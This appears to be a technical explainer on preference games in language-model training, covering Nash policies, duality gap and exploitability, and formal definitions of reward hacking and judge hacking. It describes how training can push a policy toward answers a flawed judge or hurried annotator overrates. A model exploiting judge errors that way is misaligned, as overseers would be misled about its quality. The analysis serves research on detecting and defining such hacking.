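# Exploitability and the Duality Gap in Preference Games, and Why They Do Not Measure Reward Hacking

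## What is a preference game, and what does it mean to win one?

A preference game is a two-player game that researchers use to train and compare language models. Each player chooses a model, both models answer the same question, and a judge picks one answer. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its model's answer, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A model wins the game if no rival can beat it more than half the time. Since 2023, researchers have developed a family of training methods that try to produce such a model. They track progress with the duality gap, which measures how badly the best challenger would beat the model. The judge is often another AI model used in place of people, and it may predict their preferences well or poorly.

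### Responses, policies and preferences

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains. A language model is therefore a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Researchers call this rule a policy and write it as π, with μ for a rival policy. The same policy can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and some preference games require it to do so.

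A preference function P takes a prompt and two responses, y and y', and returns P(y ≻ y'), the probability that y wins the comparison. (The prompt usually drops out of the notation.) The function has to satisfy one condition:

P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1

Every comparison has exactly one winner, and a response compared with itself wins half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests reading P(y ≻ y') as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y to y'. A value of 0.7 then means that seven in ten people would choose y, but it does not imply that y is better by any particular amount.

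The preference function extends from responses to policies by averaging. P(π ≻ μ) is the mean of P(y ≻ y') over random draws of a prompt, a response y from π, and a response y' from μ. Suppose π always gives response A, while μ gives B three-quarters of the time and C otherwise. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and beats C with probability 0.2, then P(π ≻ μ) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the policies are evenly matched.

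### Why some researchers drop the single score

The standard way to train on human comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not use a preference function directly. Developers collect pairwise comparisons, fit a reward model that gives each response a score r, and then train the policy to earn high scores. The usual bridge between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which sets

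P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y')))

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a response that leads by about 2.2 points has a probability of 0.9. Scores rank all responses in a single order, so preferences that come from scores are always transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z.

The pooled preferences of a group need not behave like that, even when each member's do. Take three people and three responses:

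| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Person 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Person 3 | Z | X | Y |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, persons 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. For a person drawn at random, P(X ≻ Y) = P(Y ≻ Z) = P(Z ≻ X) = 2/3, so each response loses to another by two to one. No scores can reproduce this, because they would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). Social choice theorists call this pattern the Condorcet paradox. Munos and colleagues give a version of it, as do Zeng and colleagues, who point out that a Bradley–Terry model would fit here only if the developers kept one person's comparisons and discarded the rest.

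It is less clear how common such cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under an assumption about how preferences arise at random, any three responses form a cycle with at least some fixed positive probability. A larger set of responses contains more separate triples, so the probability of having no cycle approaches zero as the set grows. Real annotators may have more orderly preferences than the theorem assumes. How often a single person's preferences cycle has been open to debate since at least the 1960s. AI judges can also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that repeated comparisons by one language model can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. It proposes that the model mixes several orderings, each coherent by itself, much as the group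 of three people does.

Munos and colleagues also object to scores because a reward model rates a response relative to the other responses in its training data. They prove that when the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores change with the policy that generated those responses. A preference model takes both responses as input and, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, gives the same preference for a pair regardless of which policy generated it. They acknowledge that a model fitted to limited data may still depend on the responses it was trained on. They also hope that working with preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended, but that claim needs separate evidence.

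### The game and its Nash policy

Without scores, there may be no best response. In the XYZ example, every response loses to another, so a developer can't pick a top one. In a preference game, one player picks a policy π and receives P(π ≻ μ), the other picks a policy μ and receives P(μ ≻ π), and the two payoffs always sum to 1. The developer can instead aim for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

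Always answering X fails this test, since a challenger that always answers Z wins two times in three. Always answering Y or Z fails in the same way. Choosing among the three at random with equal probability passes. A challenger that plays X meets another X a third of the time and wins half of those comparisons, meets Y a third of the time and wins 2/3, and meets Z a third of the time and wins 1/3. Its average is exactly 1/2. By symmetry, Y and Z do no better, and a challenger that mixes them only averages these results. The uniform mixture is therefore the Nash policy, as it is in rock-paper-scissors. Any other mixture loses to some challenger more than half the time. For example, a policy that answers X half the time, and Y and Z a quarter each, loses to Z with probability 13/24, or about 0.54.

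The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. When both players use this policy, they are in equilibrium. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) calls the same policy the minimax winner, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls it the von Neumann winner.

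That a Nash policy exists for every preference function, however tangled its cycles, follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee against all opponents. The theorem covers two-player constant-sum games with finitely many options in which the players may randomise, and it states that

max over π of min over μ of P(π ≻ μ) = min over μ of max over π of P(π ≻ μ)

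The left side is v. The right side is the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first. Both players have the same options, so the most the second player can guarantee itself is also v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. The two sides are equal, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. This means some policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 against every policy.

The proof needs P(π ≻ μ) to be linear in each policy's probabilities, and averaging ensures that. It also needs a finite set of responses, which a cap on response length provides. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that a policy can randomise in any proportion. A neural network may be unable to represent the required mixture, and then the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the policies the network can express.

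Winning in this sense is a modest achievement, because the Nash policy may not be the best reply to a particular opponent. Against a model that always answers X, for example, the uniform mixture wins only half the time, while Z wins two thirds of the time. Also, if one response beats every alternative, the Nash policy gives that response every time, whether the margin is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

Munos and colleagues see an advantage in mixed policies. They describe three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences cycle. A policy trained on a reward score gives everyone the same response, and switches to a different one when the share of one type rises from just under a third to just over. The Nash policy stays close to an even split among the responses and shifts only gradually, which they consider more faithful to a divided population. It is debatable whether this is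 better for the people themselves, since in the XYZ case each person gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often.

### From the game to a training method

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues first circulated in December 2023, turns the game into a training procedure with two stages. Developers first fit a preference model to human comparisons by ordinary supervised learning. They can start from a language model prompted to choose between two responses. In the second stage, the policy generates a response y to each prompt, an opponent generates y', and the preference model returns P(y ≻ y'). Leaving penalties aside, an update makes y more likely if that number is above one half and less likely if it is below. The opponent can be the policy itself (self-play), a blend of the policy with the model from which training started,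 or a copy whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past ones. A policy trained only against its latest version may cycle around the equilibrium without converging. The classical remedy is to train against the full mixture of past versions, but storing and running many large models takes a lot of memory and compute. The blended and averaged opponents are substitutes that need less of both.

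Training also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, called the reference policy π_ref. One reason is that the preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those it was trained on. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It applies to both players and changes the game, so training aims for the equilibrium of the penalised game, which may not be a Nash policy of the game without the penalty.

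Many variants have followed, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites nine. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, designed an update whose final policy, not just the average of all the policies along the way, provably approaches the equilibrium. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, replaced the single opponent with a population that includes earlier versions of the policy. However, the proofs cover idealised algorithms. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization and caution that its theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version, which uses finite samples and ratings from a language model.

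### Whose preference the game uses

P has so far stood for any preference function, but a real training run involves two. The judge, or proxy preference, P̂, is the function that training or evaluation queries. It may be a fitted preference model, a general-purpose language model instructed to compare two answers, or a group of paid annotators. The true preference, P*, is the one the designers want satisfied. The game uses only P̂, so the minimax theorem guarantees a policy that no rival beats under P̂, but that policy may still lose to a rival under P*.

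The literature often writes a single P for both the true preference probabilities and their estimates. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, because nobody observes the true probabilities. Developers estimate them from a limited number of noisy and possibly biased comparisons, often pooled across very different annotators, and existing methods then treat the estimate as fixed truth. The indifference to margins makes this worse, because when the estimate favours one response by 51 to 49, a small error can reverse the order and switch the Nash policy to the other response. Evaluation may not provide an independent check. In the main experiments of Tsai and colleagues, the AI model GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the final contest, in which one model's win rate against GPT-4o's own answers rose from 31.7%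 to 45.3%. Munos and colleagues also used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare their trained models.

The designers decide what P* refers to, and different choices give different games. If the model serves only Person 1 from the table above, P* ranks X first and the Nash policy under P* always answers X. If P* is the average of the three people's preferences, the Nash policy is the uniform mixture. P* could also be what people would choose after checking the facts and thinking the matter over, which might differ from both Person 1's preferences and the average.

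Human annotators' verdicts can differ from P*, just as an AI judge's can, partly because annotators often work fast. Suppose an annotator has a minute to compare two summaries of a long document and picks the more fluent one, which contains an invented figure. With the document open and half an hour to spare, she would have picked the other, but the dataset records her first choice. Munos and colleagues show that a perfectly fitted preference model, given unlimited data, returns exactly the probability that a random human picks y over y'. Those humans are the annotators, judging under the conditions in which they labelled the data. More data of the same kind would therefore bring P̂ closer to their hurried verdicts without bringing it closer to their considered ones. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the disputed points about RLHF the worry that a system may learn to exploit such errors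 in human judgement.

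## What does the duality gap of a policy measure, and how can it be estimated?

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a Nash policy. Suppose a challenger knows exactly how a policy π behaves and chooses the rival μ that beats it most often. Game theorists call that rival a best response to π, and its win rate minus one half is the exploitability of π. If the best response wins 58% of comparisons, the exploitability is 0.08. The duality gap is a difference between two win rates:

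DualGap(π) = max over μ of P(μ ≻ π) − min over μ of P(π ≻ μ)

The first term is the highest win rate that any challenger can reach against π. The second is the lowest win rate to which any challenger can hold π. Every comparison has exactly one winner, so P(π ≻ μ) = 1 − P(μ ≻ π). The same challenger therefore settles both terms, and the second equals 1 − max P(μ ≻ π). Substituting gives

DualGap(π) = 2 × max over μ of P(μ ≻ π) − 1

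which is twice the exploitability, or 0.16 in the example. A challenger can always copy π and win half the time, so the gap is never negative, and it cannot exceed 1 because no win rate does. It is zero when no challenger wins more than half the time, which is the definition of a Nash policy.

The maximum over all policies can be found by searching over single responses. P(μ ≻ π) is the average of the win rates P(y ≻ π) over the responses y that μ gives, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so no policy does better against π than one that always gives a response with the highest win rate. A best response can therefore be one fixed answer per prompt, even where the Nash policy has to randomise.

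With many prompts, the challenger picks its answer to each one separately, and the policy's gap is the average of its gaps on the individual prompts. The same gap can therefore arise in very different situations. For example, the gap is 0.02 if the best challenger wins 51% of comparisons on every prompt, but also if it wins every comparison on 2% of prompts and half of the comparisons on the rest.

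Papers scale the gap differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) subtract the policy's worst win rate from one half and call the result suboptimality, or the exploitability gap. Ignoring penalties, a value of 0.1 on their scale means the best challenger wins 60% of the time, while a duality gap of 0.1 means it wins 55%. Wu and colleagues give the two-sided definition for two players, but for many players they define the duality gap as the most that one player can gain by switching policy while the others keep theirs, which with two players is half the usual figure.

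### The gap in the XYZ example

In the cycle from the previous section, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. The table gives the win rate of each fixed response against four policies. The largest win rate in each row determines that policy's gap.

| Policy under test | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
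| Half X, half Y | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Half X, a quarter each Y and Z | 1/2 | 11/24 | 13/24 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| A third each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a challenger that always answers X meets another X half the time and wins half of those comparisons. It meets Y the other half of the time and wins two thirds of those. Its win rate is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, and the gap is 2 × 7/12 − 1 = 1/6.

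That row also shows that "Always X" beats the half-and-half policy 7 times in 12, even though its gap of 1/3 is twice as large. The winner of a direct contest can have the larger gap because each policy's gap depends on its worst opponent, which may be a third policy.

The gap also depends on which responses are available. Without Z, nothing beats X, and "always X" has a gap of zero. If a fourth response W beats each of the others with probability 0.9, the gap of the equal mixture of X, Y and Z rises from zero to 0.8. So a zero gap does not mean that a policy gives good answers. If X, Y and Z were all wrong answers to a medical question, their equal mixture would still have a gap of zero. Adding the correct answer would raise the gap only if the preference function gave that answer a probability above 0.5 of beating the mixture.

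The choice of preference function matters just as much. The calculations above used the average preference of three people. Under the preferences of Person 1 alone, who always picks X over Y and Z, a challenger that always answers X beats the equal mixture 5 times in 6, so the same policy has a gap of 2/3. A reported gap is therefore incomplete without its preference function. The gap under the judge's preference P̂ can differ by any amount from the gap under the true preference P*, unless some assumption relates P̂ to P*.

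### Exact calculation in small games

If there are few responses and all the pairwise probabilities are known, calculating the gap takes only arithmetic. The calculation averages each response's win probabilities over the responses that the policy gives, then takes the largest average. For a game with 100 responses, and so 10,000 pairwise probabilities, a computer can do this almost instantly.

Finding a policy with a gap of zero is slightly harder, but it can be done with linear programming. The program maximizes a number v over the probabilities π(y), requiring that the policy win at least a share v of its comparisons with each response and that the probabilities be non-negative and add up to one. By the minimax theorem, the largest possible v is 1/2, and the probabilities that reach it form a Nash policy.

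Neither calculation is possible for a language model. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the method EGPO, limited responses to 64 tokens in their language-model experiments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that still allows about 10^320 responses, and ordinary chatbot answers are much longer. Even the win rate of a single response against the policy is an average over every response the policy might give, so evaluators have to estimate it from samples. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, the 2025 paper that introduces the method ONPO, Zhang, Yu and colleagues calculate that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 yes-or-no verdicts. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

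### Lower bounds from challengers

For a language model, the practical approach is to build a strong challenger and see how often it wins. Any challenger μ gives a lower bound:

DualGap(π) ≥ 2 × P(μ ≻ π) − 1

Training a challenger is simpler than training a Nash policy. Once π is fixed, each response y has a single win rate against it, P(y ≻ π), which standard reinforcement learning can maximise as a reward. An earlier method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), has nearly the same objective. It maximises the win rate against one fixed opponent, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues object to IPO as a way to find a Nash policy, because a third policy may beat the one it produces. This isn't a problem for estimating exploitability, because the challenger only has to beat the policy under test.

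Researchers who study video games call an opponent trained for this purpose an exploiter. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents a learning algorithm with a built-in exploiter and examines how hard it is to exploit agents trained for the video-game benchmark FightLadder.

The evaluator can also construct a challenger without training, which takes less compute. For each prompt, the evaluator samples many responses, estimates how often each one beats the policy, and selects the one with the highest estimate. The final comparison has to use fresh samples. When the estimates are noisy, the highest one is often partly due to luck and overstates the response's true win rate, so a gap calculated from it might not be a lower bound. Suppose the chosen challenger wins 560 of 1,000 fresh, independent comparisons. Its win rate is 0.56 with a margin of error of about 0.03,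 so the best estimate of the lower bound on the gap is 0.12, and a cautious estimate is 0.06.

If the challenger wins only half the time, the evaluator has learned much less. The policy may be close to a Nash policy, or the search may have been too weak. Suppose one response in a billion from the reference policy would beat π 90% of the time, and nothing else beats it. The gap is then 0.8, but an evaluator who draws 1,000 responses has about one chance in a million of finding the winner, and will almost certainly report a gap near zero. A trained challenger might do better if small changes towards the winning response raised its win rate, but could stall otherwise. More search can raise the lower bound, but failed search gives no upper bound unless it covers every response or comes with an assumption about the unseen ones. A report of a failed search is more informative if it includes which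 model the challenger started from, how long it trained, and whether the same procedure had found weaknesses in policies known to have them.

Win rates against fixed opponents are even weaker evidence, since those opponents did not adapt to the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared saved versions of models trained with six methods, using 1,000 pairs of responses for each matchup. One model trained with Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, beat the reference policy 72.8% of the time. A model trained with magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) beat the reference policy 71.9% of the time but won 53.6% of its comparisons with the Nash-MD model.

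The same contests give some lower bounds on the gap under the judge that Zhou and colleagues used. One EGPO model beat another of the Nash-MD models 55.4% of the time, so the Nash-MD model's gap is at least about 0.11, subject to sampling error. None of the ten rival models in the table beat this EGPO model, so its lower bound from the table is zero. Its actual gap could still be larger, because the rivals came from other training methods and none was trained specifically to beat it.

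### What the convergence proofs guarantee

A proof about the training algorithm might give an upper bound where failed searches cannot. The simplest such proof concerns self-play with online mirror descent. In each round, the algorithm computes the win rate of every response y against the current policy, P(y ≻ π_t). It multiplies each response's probability by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Responses that beat the current policy become more likely. The policy may keep cycling, but its average over the rounds approaches a Nash policy.

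In the ONPO paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with an older method, the uniform mixture of the first T policies has a duality gap of at most a constant times T^(−1/2). Their own method, optimistic mirror descent, improves this bound to a constant times T^(−1) by forecasting win rates. Before each round, it updates the policy on the assumption that win rates will resemble those of the previous round, and afterward it corrects an auxiliary copy using the actual win rates. The forecast is good because the policy plays against itself and changes little between rounds. Making the bound 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds with the optimistic method, compared with 10,000 times as many with the older one.

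Both bounds apply to the mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random for each answer, but developers usually deploy the last policy. For that policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the Nash policy shrinks by a constant factor per round if the Nash policy is unique. It is not unique if, for example, two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, because every mixture of the two then has a gap of zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap is at most the square root of twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.005 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. The comparison table in Zhou and colleagues lists only an average-policy guarantee for ONPO, but the version of the ONPO paper published at the NeurIPS conference includes this result for the last policy.

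These rates are of little help for a real training run. Zhang and colleagues note that developers typically use only a few rounds, such as three. The constant in the bounds grows with D, the largest divergence that any policy can have from the starting policy. D is at least the logarithm of the number of responses, so for the 10^320 responses in the earlier calculation, it is at least about 737. After three rounds, the improved upper bound on the gap is therefore at least 36, but the gap can never exceed 1. Three rounds may still produce a policy with a small gap, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

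Other methods penalise departures from the reference policy, so their guarantees apply to the regularised gap. This gap replaces the plain win rate of μ against π with P(μ ≻ π) − β·KL(μ‖π_ref) + β·KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues use the fact that half of this gap equals β times the divergence of π from its best response in the penalised game. With β = 0.1, a challenger that always gives a response with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference policy incurs a penalty of about 2.1, but it can gain at most 0.5 in win rate. A policy can therefore have a regularised gap of zero and still lose to that response almost every time. For a reference policy that is uniform over N responses, Zhou and colleagues show that the plain gap is at most the regularised gap plus 2β log N. With β = 0.1, the extra term is 0.46 even with only ten responses.

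An earlier method by some of the ONPO researchers has a guarantee of this kind. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that the regularised gap of the mixture falls as T^(−1/2), and that the last policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls as 1/T. Their challengers may use only responses that the reference policy can give. Both results also assume that, throughout training, each response's probability stays within a fixed factor of its probability under the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues point out that the INPO paper does not verify this assumption and that doing so would not be easy.

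EGPO avoids that assumption. Each update first takes a trial step using the win rates against the current policy, then goes back and takes the real step using the win rates against the trial policy. This lookahead damps the circling. With exact win rates, the regularised gap of the last policy shrinks towards zero by a constant factor per update. With noisy win rates, the bound on this gap falls at the same speed but levels off at a value proportional to the variance of the noise.

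To reach a plain gap of at most ε, Zhou and colleagues use a uniform policy as both the starting point and the reference, and choose β so that the extra term 2β log N equals ε/2, where N is the number of responses. They then run the algorithm until the regularised gap is also at most ε/2. They describe the number of updates as proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. But the theorem caps the learning rate at 1/(β + 2N + 1), so the number of updates it requires also grows in proportion to N. This makes the method practical for a game with ten responses but impractical for one with 10^320. The result also requires exact win rates.

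### What the experiments measured

All these theorems concern the preference function that the algorithm queries. Zhou and colleagues define it as the true human preference and suggest that developers could obtain it by asking annotators. The ONPO and INPO papers assume an oracle that returns verdicts with the correct probabilities. All their language-model experiments use a trained model instead of people, so even a perfect guarantee would limit the gap only under that model.

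Zhou and colleagues measured a gap only in artificial games, where they drew the pairwise probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The games had ten responses when the policy was a table of probabilities and 100 when it was a small neural network. With the table and exact updates, EGPO's regularised gap fell exponentially until it reached the limits of numerical precision, at about 10^−6. This confirms their theorem in the setting for which they proved it.

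Outside that setting, Tiapkin and colleagues compared their method, Nash Prox, with several others, including EGPO, on a synthetic game in which the preferences change with the context and a neural network represents the policy. Averaged over 25 runs, the exploitability of every other method rose as well as fell during training, and they concluded that EGPO's two-step update was not enough to stabilise a neural network. Nash Prox, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy, did better. They could compute the regularised exploitability because the game was small.

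None of the four papers reports a gap for a language model. They report the following instead:

| Method | Judge during training | Judge at evaluation | Opponents at evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Preference model based on LLaMA-3-8B, or a reward model | GPT-4 models | Fixed reference answers |
| ONPO | The same preference model | GPT-4 models | Fixed reference answers |
| EGPO | Classifier based on Gemma-2-2B | The same classifier | Reference policy and rival methods |
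| Nash Prox | Preference model based on Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B | Starting model and rival methods |

INPO and ONPO also report GPT-4 ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, which involve no opponent. The EGPO figures at least all use the same judge, so they could have served as a starting point for estimating the gap under that judge. Zhou and colleagues call the classifier the "ground truth" preference, which is accurate within their experiment because the classifier defines what counts as winning. The label does not show that people would agree with the classifier's choices.

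The ONPO paper presents its benchmark results as evidence that the method benefits from its better bound on the duality gap. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers and adjusts for length, ONPO scored 48.6% to INPO's 44.2% with a Llama 3 base model, and 42.8% to 35.3% with a Mistral one. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of difficult user requests, INPO was slightly ahead with the Llama model, at 37.0% to 36.4%. The AlpacaEval improvements are sizeable, but they do not show that the duality gap shrank, because the opponent never adapted and the judge was GPT-4 rather than the LLaMA-based preference model used in training. A method could improve on this benchmark while becoming easier for a dedicated challenger to beat.

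### Why low exploitability means more in poker

Exploitability has a good reputation partly because of games such as two-player poker, where it is the average number of chips per hand that the best possible opponent would win from a strategy if the players took each seat equally often. A strategy with exploitability near zero loses little per hand on average to any opponent, even one who has studied it closely. It may win less from weak players than a strategy tailored to their mistakes, but it is strong in the ordinary sense.

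This works because the rules of poker define the payoff. They determine which hand takes the pot, and the program that computes exploitability applies the same rules as the dealer. The program therefore doesn't rely on an estimate of the rules that could be wrong. Winning chips is also the whole goal of the game, so a strategy can't win them while failing at some further purpose.

In a preference game, the payoff is the judge's verdict, and developers usually fit the judge to data. A comparable poker program would be one that learned the ranking of hands from a few thousand observed games, and learned incorrectly that a flush beats a full house. Its strategy could have an exploitability of exactly zero under that ranking, but at a real table it would bet heavily on flushes and lose to opponents with full houses.

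## What does it mean to hack a judge when there is no reward function?

The second meaning of "exploitable" applies to the judge, not the policy. Judges make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes by moving a policy towards responses that win more often under the judge's preference P̂ but less often under the true preference P*. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, and their definitions compare two reward functions. A preference game has only win rates, so it needs a definition based on win rates.

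### When two reward functions disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. (The conference version has the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair of functions is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π' with

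J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

A pair of reward functions is hackable if, for some policies π and π', one function ranks π' above π and the other ranks π above π'. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. If the first function is the proxy used in training and the second is the true reward, moving from π to π' raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Ties do not count as opposite rankings, so an unhackable proxy may give two policies the same score even when their true rewards differ.

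Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth one point when clean. Suppose the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. Whenever it scores one combination above another, the true score of the first is at least as high, so the proxy and the true score are an unhackable pair. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is truly worth twice as much.

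Some proxies are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, so it never ranks one above another. An equivalent proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, but developers who could write one would not have needed a proxy. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of reward functions is hackable on that set. Roughly, the condition means that the set includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in probabilities, as the set of all policies does.

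Randomising can make a safe proxy hackable. The proxy that gives points for the attic and the bedroom was safe, but suppose the robot can also clean all three rooms on 40% of days and nothing on the others. This policy averages 1.2 on the true reward and 0.8 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 on both. The attic-only policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

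Any probability between a third and a half would have worked. A robot that cleans everything with probability λ, and otherwise nothing, earns 3λ in true reward and 2λ in proxy reward. It matches the attic-only policy in true reward at λ = 1/3 and in proxy reward at λ = 1/2, so for any λ in between, the two rewards order these policies differently. The general argument has the same form. The two functions of a non-trivial, unhackable pair must share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixtures of these two cover every value in between, so any policy π matches one mixture in true reward and one in proxy reward. If those mixtures differed, the two functions would rank π and the mixture halfway between them in opposite orders, and the pair would be hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, so the two functions rank all policies identically.

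This short proof assumes that choosing between two policies at random is also an available policy. The assumption holds for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, because mixing two policies averages their response probabilities. It can fail in tasks with many steps. In a hallway, mixing "always left" with "always right" means picking a direction at random and keeping to it, while averaging their action probabilities means tossing a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for policies that do not store which direction was picked.

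The theorem still applies under two restrictions meant to keep only the policies that training is likely to produce. One keeps policies whose proxy reward is within some fixed distance of the best, and the other keeps policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem covers both sets because each contains open subsets.

### Finite sets and a correction

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, and for any reward function, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on a single line.

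In a set of only two policies, any non-trivial reward function ranks one above the other. A second non-trivial function either ranks them the same way, which makes the two functions equivalent, or the opposite way, which makes the pair of functions hackable. Adding mixtures of the policies does not change this, because the mixtures' visit counts lie on the line through the two policies' visit counts.

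The original proof gradually turns a reward function into its opposite. Some preference between two policies must become a tie before it reverses, and the function at the first tie is the one needed to prove the theorem. If the visit counts lie on a line, all the preferences become ties at once, and the function at that point is trivial. Otherwise there is a path that avoids trivial functions. The 2026 paper describes the omission as a minor oversight, and the rest of the proof stands.

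The corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the one a developer has may not be safe. For example, the attic-only proxy was hackable on a set of just eight policies.

### The pairwise definition

With preferences in place of rewards, the reversal concerns a single contest between two policies. A move from π to π' hacks the judge if

P̂(π' ≻ π) > 1/2 and P*(π' ≻ π) < 1/2

The judge prefers the new policy, while the true preference favours the old one.

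For single responses, this agrees with the reward definition whenever both preferences come from Bradley–Terry scores. The response with the higher score is then more likely to win, so if the preference reverses, the order of the scores does too.

The two definitions can disagree when policies randomise. Suppose π always gives a response with reward 0, while π' gives a response with reward 3 60% of the time and reward −10 otherwise. The average reward of π' is −2.2, but it wins about 57% of comparisons. Win rates reflect how often a response is worse, but once a loss is nearly certain, they barely change with how much worse the response is. Designers who care about rare disasters would therefore have reason to object to a P* that consists only of win rates, even if every comparison in it were correct.

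The pairwise definition also has a counterpart to the theorem on open subsets. Suppose policies can randomise freely over a finite set of responses and the judge is not indifferent between all of them. Then the judge is unhackable only if there is a constant c ≥ 0 such that, for every pair of responses,

P*(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 = c × (P̂(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)

The judge may exaggerate or understate every margin, but only by the same factor. A small change to a policy π that gives every response nonzero probability shifts the win rate against π under both P̂ and P*, and both shifts are linear in the change. Some small change raises one win rate and lowers the other unless the responses' margins against π are proportional under the two preferences. These margins must therefore be proportional for every such π, and it follows by linear algebra that the pairwise margins are proportional too.

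This is a demanding condition, and a judge can fail it while picking the right winner in every comparison. Consider three responses:

| Comparison | True preference P* | Judge P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B beats C | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A beats C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both preferences rank A first, B second and C third. Suppose one policy always answers B, and another answers A half the time and C half the time. Under the judge, the second policy beats the first with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Under the true preference, it does so with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The judge overstates how often A beats B and understates how often B beats C, so it favors the second policy even though that policy is worse under the true preference.

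### Measuring the size of the error

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer. A natural measure of how wrong the judge is about a move is the difference between the two win rates:

D(π', π) = P̂(π' ≻ π) − P*(π' ≻ π)

In the example above, D is 0.25. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the judge overrates π' relative to π. Swapping the policies changes its sign, and D(π, π) is always zero.

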